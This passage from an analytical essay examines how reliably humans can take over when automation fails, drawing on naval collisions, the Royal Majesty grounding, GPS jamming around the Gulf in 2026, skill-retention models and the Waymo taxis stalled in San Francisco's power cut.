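The NTSB also found that the touch-screen controls had made the crew's errors more likely. The news organisation ProPublica built a replica of the console, described in *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls*. The replica suggests that a sailor could easily overlook which station was steering or whether the two propellers were working together. ProPublica doubted that any amount of training would have been enough. That seems too pessimistic about steering, since the crew needed to press only one button and a short drill could have taught them what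 it did. But a drill would not have made the mismatched propellers easier to see. In 2019 the Navy announced that it would replace the touch screens with mechanical controls.

### Steering home by hand

About an hour after the collision, the same crew set out for Singapore without navigation equipment they could trust. The U.S. Navy report says most of the electronic navigation aids on the bridge still worked, but showed so many warnings that the crew lost confidence in them. The crew navigated by "seaman's eye", judging the ship's position by looking outside, for about five and a half hours, from about 6.30 a.m. until they entered the harbour around noon.

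Two months earlier, another destroyer, the Fitzgerald, had collided with a container ship off Japan and lost the ability to steer from its bridge. Its crew steered from a backup compartment at the stern for most of the 14 hours it took to get home. The Navy describes this method as "not often used but frequently practiced". The McCain's crew also used their ship's backup compartment, and the sailor there took control without checking where the rudders were pointing.

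The two ships are not a fair comparison of trained and untrained crews, because the Fitzgerald travelled at 3 to 5 knots with tugs beside it for much of the way, whereas the McCain's sailor had seconds to act in a crowded strait. The voyages home suggest that hours of manual work can be easier than a few minutes of confusion when, as on both ships, the crew knows what has failed, has slowed down and has help nearby.

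### Who should release the weapon?

Few published experiments examine automated weapons in any detail. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) tested how much of a targeting task a computer should do. Twelve pilots with about 100 to 5,500 hours of flying experience followed a flight path in a simulator, corrected faults on a panel of lights and gauges, and attacked ground targets. They always did the first two tasks by hand.

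In the manual trials, pilots had to find each target, identify it as a cube, sphere or pyramid, and fire the matching weapon. With partial automation, the computer found and identified the target but the pilot released the weapon. With full automation, the computer did everything, and the pilot had to count how many targets it destroyed correctly. The manual trials lasted four minutes and the automated ones six. In each automated trial, the computer chose the wrong weapon for the last target.

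The pilots responded to faults on the panel in an average of 3.28 seconds with partial automation and 3.81 seconds with full automation. If the type of automation made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance in fewer than one experiment in 20. Hancock takes the result as some support for keeping the pilot involved in releasing the weapon. He also reports that pilots followed the flight path most accurately with full automation. That finding needs checking, because the average errors he prints are smaller for manual trials than for automated ones.

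The pilots noticed almost all of the computer's mistakes, and under full automation a pilot failed to account for one only once. This is much better than the crews did in the accidents, but the task was far easier. A target appeared about once a minute, the pilots knew they would have to report the count, and they could see the shape of each target. A Patriot crew might wait all day for a target and then see only a symbol on a screen. The pilots were also civilian volunteers, and none had to continue by hand for long after the automation failed.

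The Gettysburg's captain had the same authority as Hancock's pilots under partial automation, since the ship did not fire until he decided to. That authority did not protect the Super Hornets because he based his decision on a false identification. Human control over firing is most useful when the person has a separate way to check the target. A designer could provide one by giving the operator a second sensor or a reliable voice link to the carrier. Another button to confirm the launch would add little if the operator pressed it based on the same faulty data.

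### What military accidents leave unmeasured

The experiments with automated cars timed drivers from an alert that told them to take over, but none of these military crews got an alert that told them what was wrong. The Patriot's false track looked like a real missile, and the Gettysburg's watch did not know that the IFF equipment was failing. The McCain's helmsman did warn the crew, but the warning led them to look for a steering failure that had not happened. Before a crew can take over, however quickly, they have to discover which part of the job is now theirs.

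The accidents provide much less evidence about how quickly military skills fade because, like the studies of working airline pilots, they lack an earlier measurement of the same people's skill. The Army cut training for Patriot crews before the shootdowns, but it is unknown how much better crews with the old training would have done.

As with airliners, researchers can't calculate a failure rate from the accidents, because investigators seldom write about crews who recognise a friendly aircraft and hold their fire. Researchers would need to count how often friendly aircraft approached a ship whose identification systems were faulty. Air Force Times reports that the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023, but that figure doesn't count approaches by friendly aircraft. Secrecy adds to the difficulty, as the Navy removed many of the investigators' conclusions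 from the public version of the Gettysburg report and had parts of the McCain report withheld.

An armed force could collect better evidence by disabling the identification system without warning during attacks in its own simulators, and comparing crews who had recently practised without it with crews who had not. The rarest and worst outcome would be a crew firing at a friendly aircraft. If practice halved the share of attacks in which this happened, from 20 to 10 percent, researchers would need about 200 simulated attacks in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A crew can be surprised only once or twice before it starts to expect the fault, so the study would need many crews.

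Measuring how long each crew takes to question an unknown contact would require far fewer trials, because every attack would provide data even if nobody fired. If the trials continued for several hours after the identification system failed, they would also show whether crews who recover from the first surprise can keep identifying aircraft by hand when they are tired and more attacks arrive.

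## How reliable is a human backup under special conditions?

A crew that is tired, surprised and under attack is a less reliable backup than the same crew on a quiet day. One way to estimate the difference is to treat the person as a standby component, like an emergency generator that has to start, deliver enough power and keep running until the mains supply returns. The chance that the person does the job is then

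H = A × S × E

where A is the chance that the operator takes over in time, S is the chance that their skill is then adequate, and E is the chance that they last for the required unaided time, T. Suppose disqualifying errors, meaning errors bad enough to end the mission, occur at a steady rate of μ per hour. The chance of getting through T hours without one is

E = exp(−μT)

If the automation fails with probability F, then

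chance of mission failure ≈ F × (1 − H)

This is approximate because it leaves out missions that fail while the automation is working, including those in which an operator wrongly switches it off.

### A worked example

All the inputs in this table are invented. They show how the formula behaves and do not describe any real system.

| | Normal conditions | Special conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the automation fails (F) | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
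| Chance of taking over in time (A) | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| Chance that skill is adequate (S) | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| Disqualifying errors per hour (μ) | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Required unaided time (T) | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| Chance of lasting that long (E) | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Reliability of the person (H) | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Chance of mission failure | 0.00001 | 0.0047 |

The human backup copes nine times out of ten in normal conditions, but only about half the time in special ones. A mission is almost 500 times as likely to fail in special conditions, because the automation is 100 times as likely to fail and the person about five times as likely.

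Suppose that one mission in a hundred meets special conditions. Out of a million missions, about 10 of the 990,000 normal ones fail, and about 47 of the 10,000 under special conditions fail. One percent of the missions therefore accounts for about 83 percent of the failures. Special conditions would still account for half the failures if only one mission in 485 met them.

Improving only one human factor has a limited effect. If crews in special conditions took over as reliably as they do in normal ones, the chance of mission failure would fall from 0.0047 to 0.0041. Restoring their skill to the normal level would instead lower it to 0.0037, and shortening the episode from six hours to two would lower it to 0.0035, a reduction of about a quarter. The factors multiply, so a crew that takes over promptly can still fail because it is unskilled or tired. Returning all four human factors to normal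 would cut the chance of failure to about 0.001.

### Why the failures come together

A storm can knock out a ship's electronics, keep the crew awake all night and close the nearest harbour. The same event then disables the machine, weakens the people who have to take over and lengthens their task, so the failures are not independent.

A planner who relied on the person's average reliability would underestimate the risk. Across all the missions in the example, that average is 0.90, and the automation fails 199 times in a million missions. Multiplying 199 by the remaining 0.10 predicts 20 mission failures, but the actual number is 56. Few missions take place in special conditions, but about half of the automation failures happen there, where the person is also less reliable. As a result, the person copes with only 72 percent of automation failures. Tests in average conditions can't reveal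 this, however many crews take part.

Dependence can also make the multiplied estimate too low. Suppose one crew in ten is exhausted and would take over too late and fly badly, while the others would take over in time and fly well. Separate tests would give A = 0.9 and S = 0.9, for a product of 0.81. But every crew that takes over in time also flies well, so the true figure is 0.9. To avoid this error, researchers have to measure S among the crews that took over in time, and E among those that also had adequate skill.

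*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* makes the related argument that a single reliability score is misleading for machines, because a rifle that rarely jams in a laboratory may jam more often in a forest, and more often still in a desert. It proposes asking whether a system is reliable for a given task and a given user. For example, a trained marine keeps clearing sand out of the rifle, which makes it less likely to jam. Skill can thus lower F as well as raise S, an effect the formula leaves out.

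### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

Several safeguards can fail together when a ship loses satellite navigation. On 9 June 1995 the passenger ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to its GPS antenna came loose about 52 minutes later. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its heading and speed without allowing for wind or current. The autopilot did not detect the change and kept steering along what looked like the planned route.

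The receiver's only warnings were a one-second series of chirps and some small letters on its screen. The receiver was in the chart room behind the bridge console, where the officers on watch were unlikely to hear the chirps. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the cruise industry, calls this a "silent" failure.

Wind and sea pushed the ship steadily to the west. At 10.25 p.m. on 10 June it ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where the officers thought they were. No one was injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB says the error went unnoticed for more than 34 hours, although by its own times the ship ran aground about 33 and a half hours after the failure.

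The drift averaged about half a knot, which at the ship's speed of 14 knots is a two-degree error in direction. After an hour the ship would have been only half a mile off course. That would not have seemed odd to the officers, because near Bermuda they expected GPS to differ by up to a mile from Loran-C, a separate navigation system that used radio stations on land.

The ship had several other safeguards, and the table gives the reasons they did not help.

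| Safeguard | Why it did not reveal the error |
|---|---|
| Hourly positions plotted on a chart | The officers copied them from the GPS receiver. |
| Alarm for a doubtful position | It compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning. Both now used the same heading and speed, so they agreed. |
| Route map on the radar screen | It relied on the same false position. |
| Depth alarm | It was still at the harbour setting of zero metres instead of the usual three. |
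| Looking for the first buoy | Another buoy, marking a wreck, appeared on the radar at about the expected time and place. |

The chart, the position alarm and the radar map all relied on the false position, so they could not reveal the error. The depth alarm was independent and might have given the crew as much as 40 minutes' warning. Loran-C was also independent, and it showed the correct position when the ship grounded. The chief officer testified that he had compared it with GPS at 5 p.m. and 6 p.m. and found them about a mile apart. If the GPS error had grown steadily, the gap at 5 p.m. would have been about 14 miles. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

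The officer on the next watch told the captain he had seen the second buoy when he had not. Lookouts reported red lights to him and later blue and white water ahead, but he did nothing. About five minutes before the grounding, the ship suddenly veered and he switched to manual steering, but he still did not know where the ship was.

In the formula, A was close to zero for most of the voyage. S and E mattered little, because the officers knew how to steer and could have navigated with Loran-C. Visibility that afternoon was at least ten miles and waves were no more than three feet, which shows that safeguards can fail together without a storm or an enemy. The NTSB suggests that the officers may have thought a second source of position unnecessary because GPS had worked well for three and a half years.

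### Ships without satellite navigation in 2026

A jammer can affect every ship in the area, whereas a loose cable affects only one. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, while spoofing replaces them with false ones, so a receiver reports the wrong position. Armed forces do both to mislead drones and missiles. Hunt (2026), in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*, reports that interference disrupted more than 1,100 commercial ships in and around the Gulf on 28 February 2026, the day the war with Iran began. The count comes from Windward, a shipping intelligence firm. Some ships' equipment showed them at airports or at a nuclear power plant.

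Another firm, Lloyd's List Intelligence, logged 1,735 cases of interference affecting 655 ships between the start of the war and 3 March. Each case typically lasted three to four hours. The affected ships averaged two or three cases each, or about nine hours of interference in four days. A ship takes about two and a half hours to pass through a 30-mile strait, so a crew that lost the signal at the entrance could not count on getting it back before the exit.

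The interference continued for months. The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026) quotes an expert witness telling a UK parliamentary hearing that 970 ships a day were jammed in the Strait of Hormuz in June. *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026), from UKMTO, the British office that monitors threats to merchant ships, implies only about 640 complete passages through the strait in the 30 days to early July, or 21 a day. This count misses ships that had switched off AIS, the system through which ships broadcast their positions. Even so, most of the 970 were probably at anchor or waiting nearby, where navigation is less demanding.

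During the war, crews had to navigate by hand in more dangerous conditions than usual. A ship without a reliable GPS position may broadcast a false one over AIS, so other crews see it in the wrong place. Naval analysts also expected ships to crowd into anchorages as their operators delayed the passage, leaving less room to manoeuvre and raising the risk of collision. Crews could also come under fire, and The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf* reports attacks on at least two ships within 24 hours.

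Some crews coped by avoiding the task. Hunt reports that some tankers turned back and others disappeared from AIS. Turning back is a good way to shorten T if the water behind the ship is safe, but it helps little when a tanker is already halfway through the strait.

Radio can also help crews notice a GPS failure. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes how seven ships approaching Long Beach reported GPS problems by radio late on 29 January. A crew that hears six other ships report the same problem knows that its own receiver is not at fault. Widespread jamming may therefore be easier to notice than a loose cable on one ship, which would raise A.

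There is less evidence about aircraft. Jacobs, in *GPS is getting jammed in the Strait of Hormuz*, mentions that interference was blamed for disrupting the navigation of aircraft over Europe, including one carrying the President of the European Commission. This does not establish that interference was the cause, or how much the pilots had to do by hand. Airliners also have inertial reference units, which work without satellites. If those failed as well, the crew would have to navigate by radio beacon, which none of the 747 pilots in the simulator study had practised.

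H can't be calculated from any of these counts. They record how many ships lost the signal, but H depends on how many carried on without it and how many of those got into trouble. A ship that waited at anchor until the signal returned provides no evidence about its crew's skill.

By November 2026, shipping companies were telling captains to retrain in basic navigation, according to The National. The UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency had urged ships to make sure they could manage without GPS. But some systems have no manual substitute. Major General Paul Tedman, a former head of UK Space Command, told a hearing that soldiers trained with map and compass would be less effective, because about 3,000 systems in an army brigade rely on space.

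### Why retraining can come too late

The advice to retrain reached captains more than eight months after the mass interference began. Gan and Gan calculate how much skill an organisation needs in advance if new training takes time to have an effect. Suppose it needs a skill level of 1, loses a tenth of its skill in each period, and has to wait four periods before new training counts. If it starts with exactly 1, its skill over the next three periods is

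0.9, 0.81 and 0.729

so it falls below the requirement at once. To have 1 left in the last period before the new training counts, it needs a starting stock K such that

K × 0.9³ = 1, which gives K = 1 / 0.729 ≈ 1.372

The exponent is three because the organisation loses skill three times before the training arrives in the fourth period. More generally, if a share q of the skill survives each period and training takes L periods, the starting stock must be at least q^−(L−1) times the requirement. With the same loss rate and a delay of eight periods, the organisation would have to start with more than twice the skill it needs.

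The calculation assumes that people do not improve by doing the work during the interruption. That is probably too pessimistic for a navigator who uses paper charts every day, though not for one whose ship waits at anchor. Training already under way when the automation failed also reduces the stock required.

### Why a better machine can leave a weaker reserve

In the Gan and Gan model, the organisation with the best automated checker keeps the least human skill, because extra skill adds little while the checker works.

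Their model uses d′, the measure of how well an observer tells targets from non-targets. The squares of the contributions add up:

d′² = baseline + human skill + checker

The baseline of 0.25 represents what people can do without special training. The weakest checker contributes 2.25 and the best contributes 16. If the organisation accepts false alarms on 5 percent of sound work, it detects a share Φ(d′ − 1.645) of the errors. The table applies this formula to a skill level of 0.48, which the organisation with the best checker keeps, and shows the effect of adding one unit.

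| | Errors detected now | With one more unit of skill |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest checker working | 53.2% | 63.7% |
| Best checker working | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| No checker | 21.5% | 37.1% |

With the best checker, the extra training would raise detection by only 0.2 percentage points in normal operation. It would add almost 16 points when the checker is unavailable, but in the model that happens only a fifth of the time. An organisation that weighs the cost of training against the expected harm therefore decides not to pay for it.

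Relying on the best checker can be sensible. Over a long period, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the one with the weakest. During interruptions, however, it misses 41.3 percent, compared with 23.0 percent for the other. If rebuilding starts at once, detection rises from 21.5 percent to 62.6 percent after five periods and 71.5 percent after ten.

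But the comparison assumes that errors are equally common whether or not the checker is working. If a software update both disables the checker and introduces faults, errors will be more common during interruptions. A rough calculation from the model's figures suggests that, if both organisations keep the same reserves, the best checker becomes the worse choice once errors are more than about 2.7 times as frequent during interruptions as at other times.

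An organisation could instead set a minimum standard for interruptions. In the model, a requirement to detect at least half the errors at all times adds nothing to the cost with the two weaker checkers and about 15 percent with the best one. The organisation could also accept more false alarms during an interruption. Allowing false alarms on 20 percent of sound work, rather than 5 percent, would raise initial detection with the best checker's reserve from 21.5 to 50.6 percent. The tankers that turned back are an example of a similar trade-off, since some of them would probably have got through safely.

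### When firms keep a human fallback

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, ask when a profit-seeking firm keeps its workers skilled enough to take over from an AI system. In their two-period model, the AI does better work than the worker whenever it functions, so involving the worker lowers output now. The firm may still involve the worker to keep them skilled in case the AI fails later.

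Workers in the model lose skill when they leave the job to the AI and gain it when they take part. The share of the work that must pass through the worker to keep their skill steady is

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

where π is the chance that the AI fails, γ is the rate at which skill erodes and φ is the rate of learning. In one of the paper's examples, γ is 0.3 and φ is 0.5. If the AI fails 45 percent of the time, the worker has to be involved in 57 percent of the work. If it fails only 5 percent of the time, the figure is 92 percent, because failures give the worker practice and there are now fewer of them. This puts Bainbridge's argument about successful automation into a formula.

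But the less often the firm expects the AI to fail, the less it gains from keeping a skilled worker in reserve. It chooses a target level of skill and gives the most practice to the least skilled workers, who are the cheapest to bring up to that level. It gives no practice to workers who would stay above the target without it.

The two models give different results for an AI system that gets better at its job but fails just as often. In Singh and colleagues' model, a single firm that expects this improvement does not change its target, because the worker's skill affects later output only when the AI is down. In Gan and Gan's model, the improvement reduces the reserve, because people also help find errors while the checker works, and a better checker makes their help less valuable. The right assumption depends on the job. The Royal Majesty's officers were supposed to check GPS against other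 sources, so Gan and Gan's model fits them better. A driver who is reading while a Level 3 car drives itself contributes nothing until the handover, so this case is closer to Singh and colleagues' model.

Singh and colleagues also consider workers who can move to a rival that pays the same wages. Some of the benefit of training then goes to the next employer. If workers care little about gaining skills, firms provide less practice than a firm without rivals would. If workers care a lot, firms may compete for them by offering practice, and may give the most to those who are already highly skilled.

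Both models mainly concern S. They assume that somebody knows the automation has failed, and neither accounts for how surprise or fatigue worsens a person's performance. An organisation could follow either model and still lose a ship because the crew missed a one-second alarm.

### Which of the numbers anyone has measured

The inputs to the formula differ greatly in how well researchers know them.

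| Quantity | Closest measurement | What remains an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| F | Counts of ships affected by interference | The chance of failure on a given voyage |
| A | Takeover times of drivers who expected an alert | How often people notice a silent failure in time |
| S | Simulator tests of airline pilots | How well the same skills hold up in special conditions |
| μ | Students' test scores during 54 hours of work without sleep | How often operators make disqualifying errors after losing their automation |
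| T | Distances, speeds and the length of past interference | How long an enemy can prolong the episode |
| Skill lost per period | Average decline on laboratory tasks | The tenth per period in the retraining example |

The steady error rate is also an assumption, and tiredness probably makes μ rise during a long episode. If μ began at 0.05 per hour and rose by 0.01 every hour, the chance of lasting six hours would be 0.62 instead of 0.74, and H would fall from 0.53 to 0.45. Gan and Gan describe their parameters as "illustrative, not estimated", and the other model's parameters are also assumed.

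The measurements also come from different people doing different jobs, so multiplying a driver's A by a pilot's S and a student's E would not describe any real operator. It would be better to test H directly. A shipping company could put crews in a simulator at the end of a night watch, corrupt the satellite signal without telling them, add heavy traffic and see whether they complete the passage. If 29 crews in a row succeeded, the company could be 95 percent confident that H was at least 0.9 in those conditions. It would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show with the same confidence that an automated system fails no more than once in 10,000 missions. Testing the crews takes far fewer trials because a backup can be useful without being nearly as reliable as the machine. The test would not apply to a drone that has lost its radio link, since its operator can't take over.

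## How much autonomy should the machine be given?

The less a designer can rely on a human backup, the stronger the case for a machine that manages without one. Frizell et al. (2024) describe autonomy as the ability to act and make decisions without being controlled, and consider it in two dimensions, time and scope. An autopilot that holds a ship's heading across open ocean for six hours works alone for a long time but has a narrow scope, because it can't decide to turn back. A driverless taxi that crosses a city for ten minutes before asking a person for advice has a wider scope but works alone for less time. In choosing the time and scope, a designer also decides what is left for the person to do when the machine fails.

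### Four answers

Some people want to keep the operator able to do the whole task. Bainbridge leaned this way when she proposed a short period of hands-on control in every shift, and the FAA similarly encourages airline pilots to fly by hand. Designers cannot foresee every fault, and a person who can do the whole job may cope with one the designers missed. But the operator has to practise all of it, including parts that rarely come up. An airline can easily leave something out, as happened with the 747 pilots who had never practised navigating by radio beacon.

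A designer can expect the operator only to bring the task to a safe state. A driver who is too tired to drive home may still be able to reach the hard shoulder. The operator needs to learn only a short procedure, which is easier to practise and test than the whole job. Bainbridge thought manual shutdown could work in plants that the operator could leave alone for several minutes.

Another option is to give the machine its own fallback so that it doesn't rely on the person, who may be asleep or absent, as in SAE International's Levels 4 and 5. The argument for this is that someone who has had nothing to do for hours is poorly prepared to take over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge also wanted an automatic response to failures that unfold within seconds.

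The remaining answer is to limit automation so that people stay involved and in practice. Hancock recommends that pilots keep control of weapons release, because the pilots in his experiment responded faster to other faults when they had that control. *What to Automate* (2013) attributes many of automation's unexpected problems to designers fixing its type and level in advance. The type is the kind of mental work the machine supports, such as sensing or deciding, and the level is how the machine and the person divide control. A designer could instead let the level vary, so that the machine hands back some work in quiet periods and takes on more when the person is busy.

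### Comparing the time needed with the time people can manage

Suppose W is the time between the failure and the point at which nobody can prevent the harm, and V is the time the operator needs to gain steady control, not just to make a first response. If L is the operator's endurance and T is the required unaided time, a human backup is defensible only if

V ≤ W and L ≥ T

The operator must also have the skill to do the work. V and L should describe the slowest operators with the least endurance the designer is prepared to rely on, not the average operator.

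| Answer | When it is defensible |
|---|---|
| Keep the operator able to do the whole task | Operators take over within W, last for T and regularly practise everything they would have to do. |
| Ask only for a safe state | Operators take over within W, and a safe state is close enough for them to reach. |
| Give the machine its own fallback | The fallback still works in the conditions that made the automation fail. |
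| Limit the automation | The benefit when the automation fails outweighs the cost while it works. |

If V is greater than W, no amount of endurance will help, and the designer has to either provide a machine fallback or not build the system. If V is less than W but L is less than T, the designer can look for a nearer safe state or add people to share the work.

Limiting the automation involves a different comparison, because it has a cost on every mission. It is safer overall if

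F × (q₁ − q₂) > r

where F is the chance that the automation fails on a mission, q₁ is the chance that the person mishandles the failure if the machine normally does more of the work, q₂ is the same chance if the machine does less, and r is the extra risk of an accident from using less automation while it works. Suppose that people mishandle 2 percent of failures with more automation and 1 percent with less, and that using less automation causes five extra accidents in a million missions. Limiting it is then safer only if the automation fails more than once in 2,000 missions. If it fails once in 20,000, limiting it would have to reduce the share of mishandled failures by ten percentage points to be worthwhile. People who are rarely called on may lose that much skill, so a more reliable machine does not settle the question by itself.

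### A motorway car, an airliner and an air defence unit

A car travelling at 30 metres per second reaches a stationary queue 90 metres ahead in three seconds. Drivers in the experiments took almost that long on average to make a first response, and much longer to steer steadily. A driver who has been reading therefore cannot be the fallback for a sudden failure, and the car has to brake or steer by itself. Endurance hardly matters, because the driver needs to drive manually for ten minutes at most. Letting the driver look away is defensible if the car can handle urgent failures alone and asks the driver to take over only when there is plenty of time, such as before a motorway exit. UN Regulation 157 takes this approach.

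A Level 2 car has no such fallback, so it depends on a driver who is already paying attention. This is a reason to leave the driver enough to do. A hands-free Level 2 system is harder to defend than either a simpler system or a Level 3 car, because it takes away more of the driver's work without giving them more time to respond.

An airliner crew usually has longer to gain control, although Air France flight 447 was stalling within a minute. The crew may then have to fly for one to three hours. An airliner's safe state is a completed landing, so asking the crew only to reach that state saves them little work. Two pilots taking turns can plausibly last three hours, but nobody has measured this, and the simulator studies suggest that navigation and diagnosis are their weakest skills. The best option is to keep crews practised in the whole task and to make it easier, for example with a separate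 system that can hold altitude and heading if the main autopilot fails.

Some light aircraft have an automatic emergency landing system, which chooses an airport and lands if the pilot is incapacitated. This makes sense when a pilot flying alone can no longer fly the aircraft, but it is a weaker safeguard against equipment failure. An automatic landing system that relied on flight 447's blocked probes would have lost its airspeed data just as the autopilot did. United flight 232 had no working control surfaces, so a computer could not have moved them either.

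Flight 447 is also relevant to proposals for one pilot to fly the cruise alone while the other rests. Its captain was resting when the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft had stalled by the time he returned. A lone pilot would have had to fly, diagnose the fault and call for help during the hardest part of the flight. If that pilot had collapsed, nobody would have been flying until the other arrived. An aircraft operated this way would need to fly itself safely for several minutes and wake the resting pilot, even after the failures that now disconnect an autopilot. The accident does not show that a second pilot at the controls would prevent such a crash, since flight 447 had two.

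How much autonomy an air defence unit should give its machine depends on the target. A ballistic missile may arrive in under a minute, so the machine has to carry out most of the steps itself. An aircraft can take about five times as long to cover the same distance, which leaves time to check its identity by radio or with another sensor. A person can therefore still decide whether to fire. But giving someone a veto doesn't guarantee that they will be a good backup. Hawley doubts that people can effectively supervise a system that rarely needs them.

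Jamming or damage could disable the automation for days, and may also disable the machine's fallback. No single crew can keep working for that long, so the unit needs several crews who have practised fighting without the system. None of the four answers fully meets the test in this case, because T has no known upper limit.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

The case for limiting automation rests on the idea that the more of people's work a machine does, the worse they cope when it fails. Researchers call the machine's share of the work the degree of automation. It is higher if a machine acts without asking than if it offers a choice, and higher if it selects an action than if it only analyses information.

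The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which combined 18 studies. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise the results in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. With more automation, people performed better and had less work to do as long as the system functioned, but they were less aware of the situation and performed worse once the automation failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

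The meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each study and correlated the degree of automation with performance, on a scale from −1 to +1. The average correlation was +0.51 for routine performance (16 studies) and −0.34 for performance after a failure (nine studies). The relationship seemed much stronger when the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action, with an average of −0.90 after a failure, but that figure came from at most six studies. Rankings also omit the size of each difference, so they suggest that q₁ is greater than q₂ in the inequality above, but not by how much, which a designer needs to know.

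Most of the participants were students doing simplified tasks. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the idea with licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear control room. Eight crews worked through operating procedures by hand and with three degrees of computer support, and had to deal with a valve that stuck open. The crews' awareness of the situation improved with more automation, but the researchers found no effect on workload or on how well the crews handled the failure.

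Wickens and colleagues raised five objections:

- The valve failed, while the computer support that the experiment varied did not.
- The awareness test asked crews which measurements were important. Someone can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
- The crews themselves reported more difficulty staying in the loop as automation increased.
- Eight crews may be too few to reveal a real difference.
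- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not test the whole trade-off.

The objection about the valve is only partly convincing. The computer could not continue the procedure once the valve had stuck, so the crew lost its help, as happens in situations the automation was not built for. But wrong advice and a sudden shutdown are different kinds of failure, and a crew could respond well to one kind and badly to another. The objection about the awareness test is stronger, because knowing which measurements matter is close to general knowledge of the plant, whereas a crew taking over needs to know the current values of those measurements.

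In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions. They added data from two more test scenarios and again found no significant effect on response time or performance. The added data partly address the objection about the number of crews but do not provide the missing comparison with routine work.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubted level-of-automation models before this experiment. Their 2018 paper, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, presented four studies that had disillusioned them. They also argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that researchers can't reliably predict performance in a control room from general laboratory findings. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, also studied a complex control task and found that performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation. Workload fell in both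 normal and disrupted periods. But a disruption during which the automation keeps working is a poor test of what happens when it stops.

The laboratory evidence makes it reasonable to expect people to recover less well if a machine chooses the actions, particularly if they have stopped following it. The evidence does not justify a general rule that less automation is safer, and Wickens and colleagues consider it unsettled whether the findings apply to complex workplaces. The experiments also mainly test people who have been out of the loop for a single session. An operator could do well in all of them and still lose the skill over the following year, so a control room that increases its automation would need to retest the same crews after several months.

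### Driverless taxis in a power cut

Waymo operates taxis in which nobody is expected to drive. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also sent so many requests at once that the assistants fell behind, and some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion.

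Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, a more detailed account.

| Time on 20 December | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 12 p.m. | The cars begin to detect dark signals, without notable problems. |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to their depots because its own facilities have lost power. |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number, and replies take longer. |
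| About 5.55 p.m. | Waymo suspends the service. |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of the company's cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the rest by hand. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, and that it's not always certain a car needed help.

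San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which agrees with Waymo's percentage. It also reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is probably the number of stops, since only 829 robotaxis were in the area and each stopped about twice on average.

SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo vehicles obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency workers 31 times, and that someone waited on hold for 53 minutes. A stopped car that is blocking an ambulance has not reached a safe state, even if stopping was safe for its passengers.

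A shared pool of assistants can work well on an ordinary day and fail in a blackout. Suppose 800 cars share 20 assistants and each request takes 30 seconds, so the assistants can answer 2,400 requests an hour. These figures are invented because Waymo declined to tell the city how many assistants it had for each car. If each car asks for help about once an hour, the assistants are busy a third of the time. If a blackout makes every car ask after every six minutes of driving, the assistants can reach each one only once every 20 minutes, so it drives for six minutes and stands still for 14. Waymo would need about 62 assistants to keep up. With 20 assistants and cars that asked a third as often, each car would stand still for about two minutes in every 20.

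Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the event an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars (Fortune, 2025). He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began having trouble. The timeline partly supports him, because nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. But the software determined how often the cars requested help, so the two kinds of failure are hard to separate.

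Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there need to ask less often. These changes address the cause of the backlog, but they would help less if the cars could not contact anyone. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, and warns that frozen robotaxis could block emergency routes after an earthquake, flood or fire. Stanford CIS describes stranded robotaxis blocking one another and suggests that someone may have to move them in a particular order, which is difficult if the company treats each car separately.

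A driverless car still relies on people when it is uncertain, and the relevant time is how long it can manage without them. On 20 December, cars at many intersections could not manage for long enough. A car with no connection should be able to cross or leave an intersection, park out of the way and let emergency vehicles past, so that a slow reply from an assistant is only an inconvenience.

### Drones that lose contact with their operator

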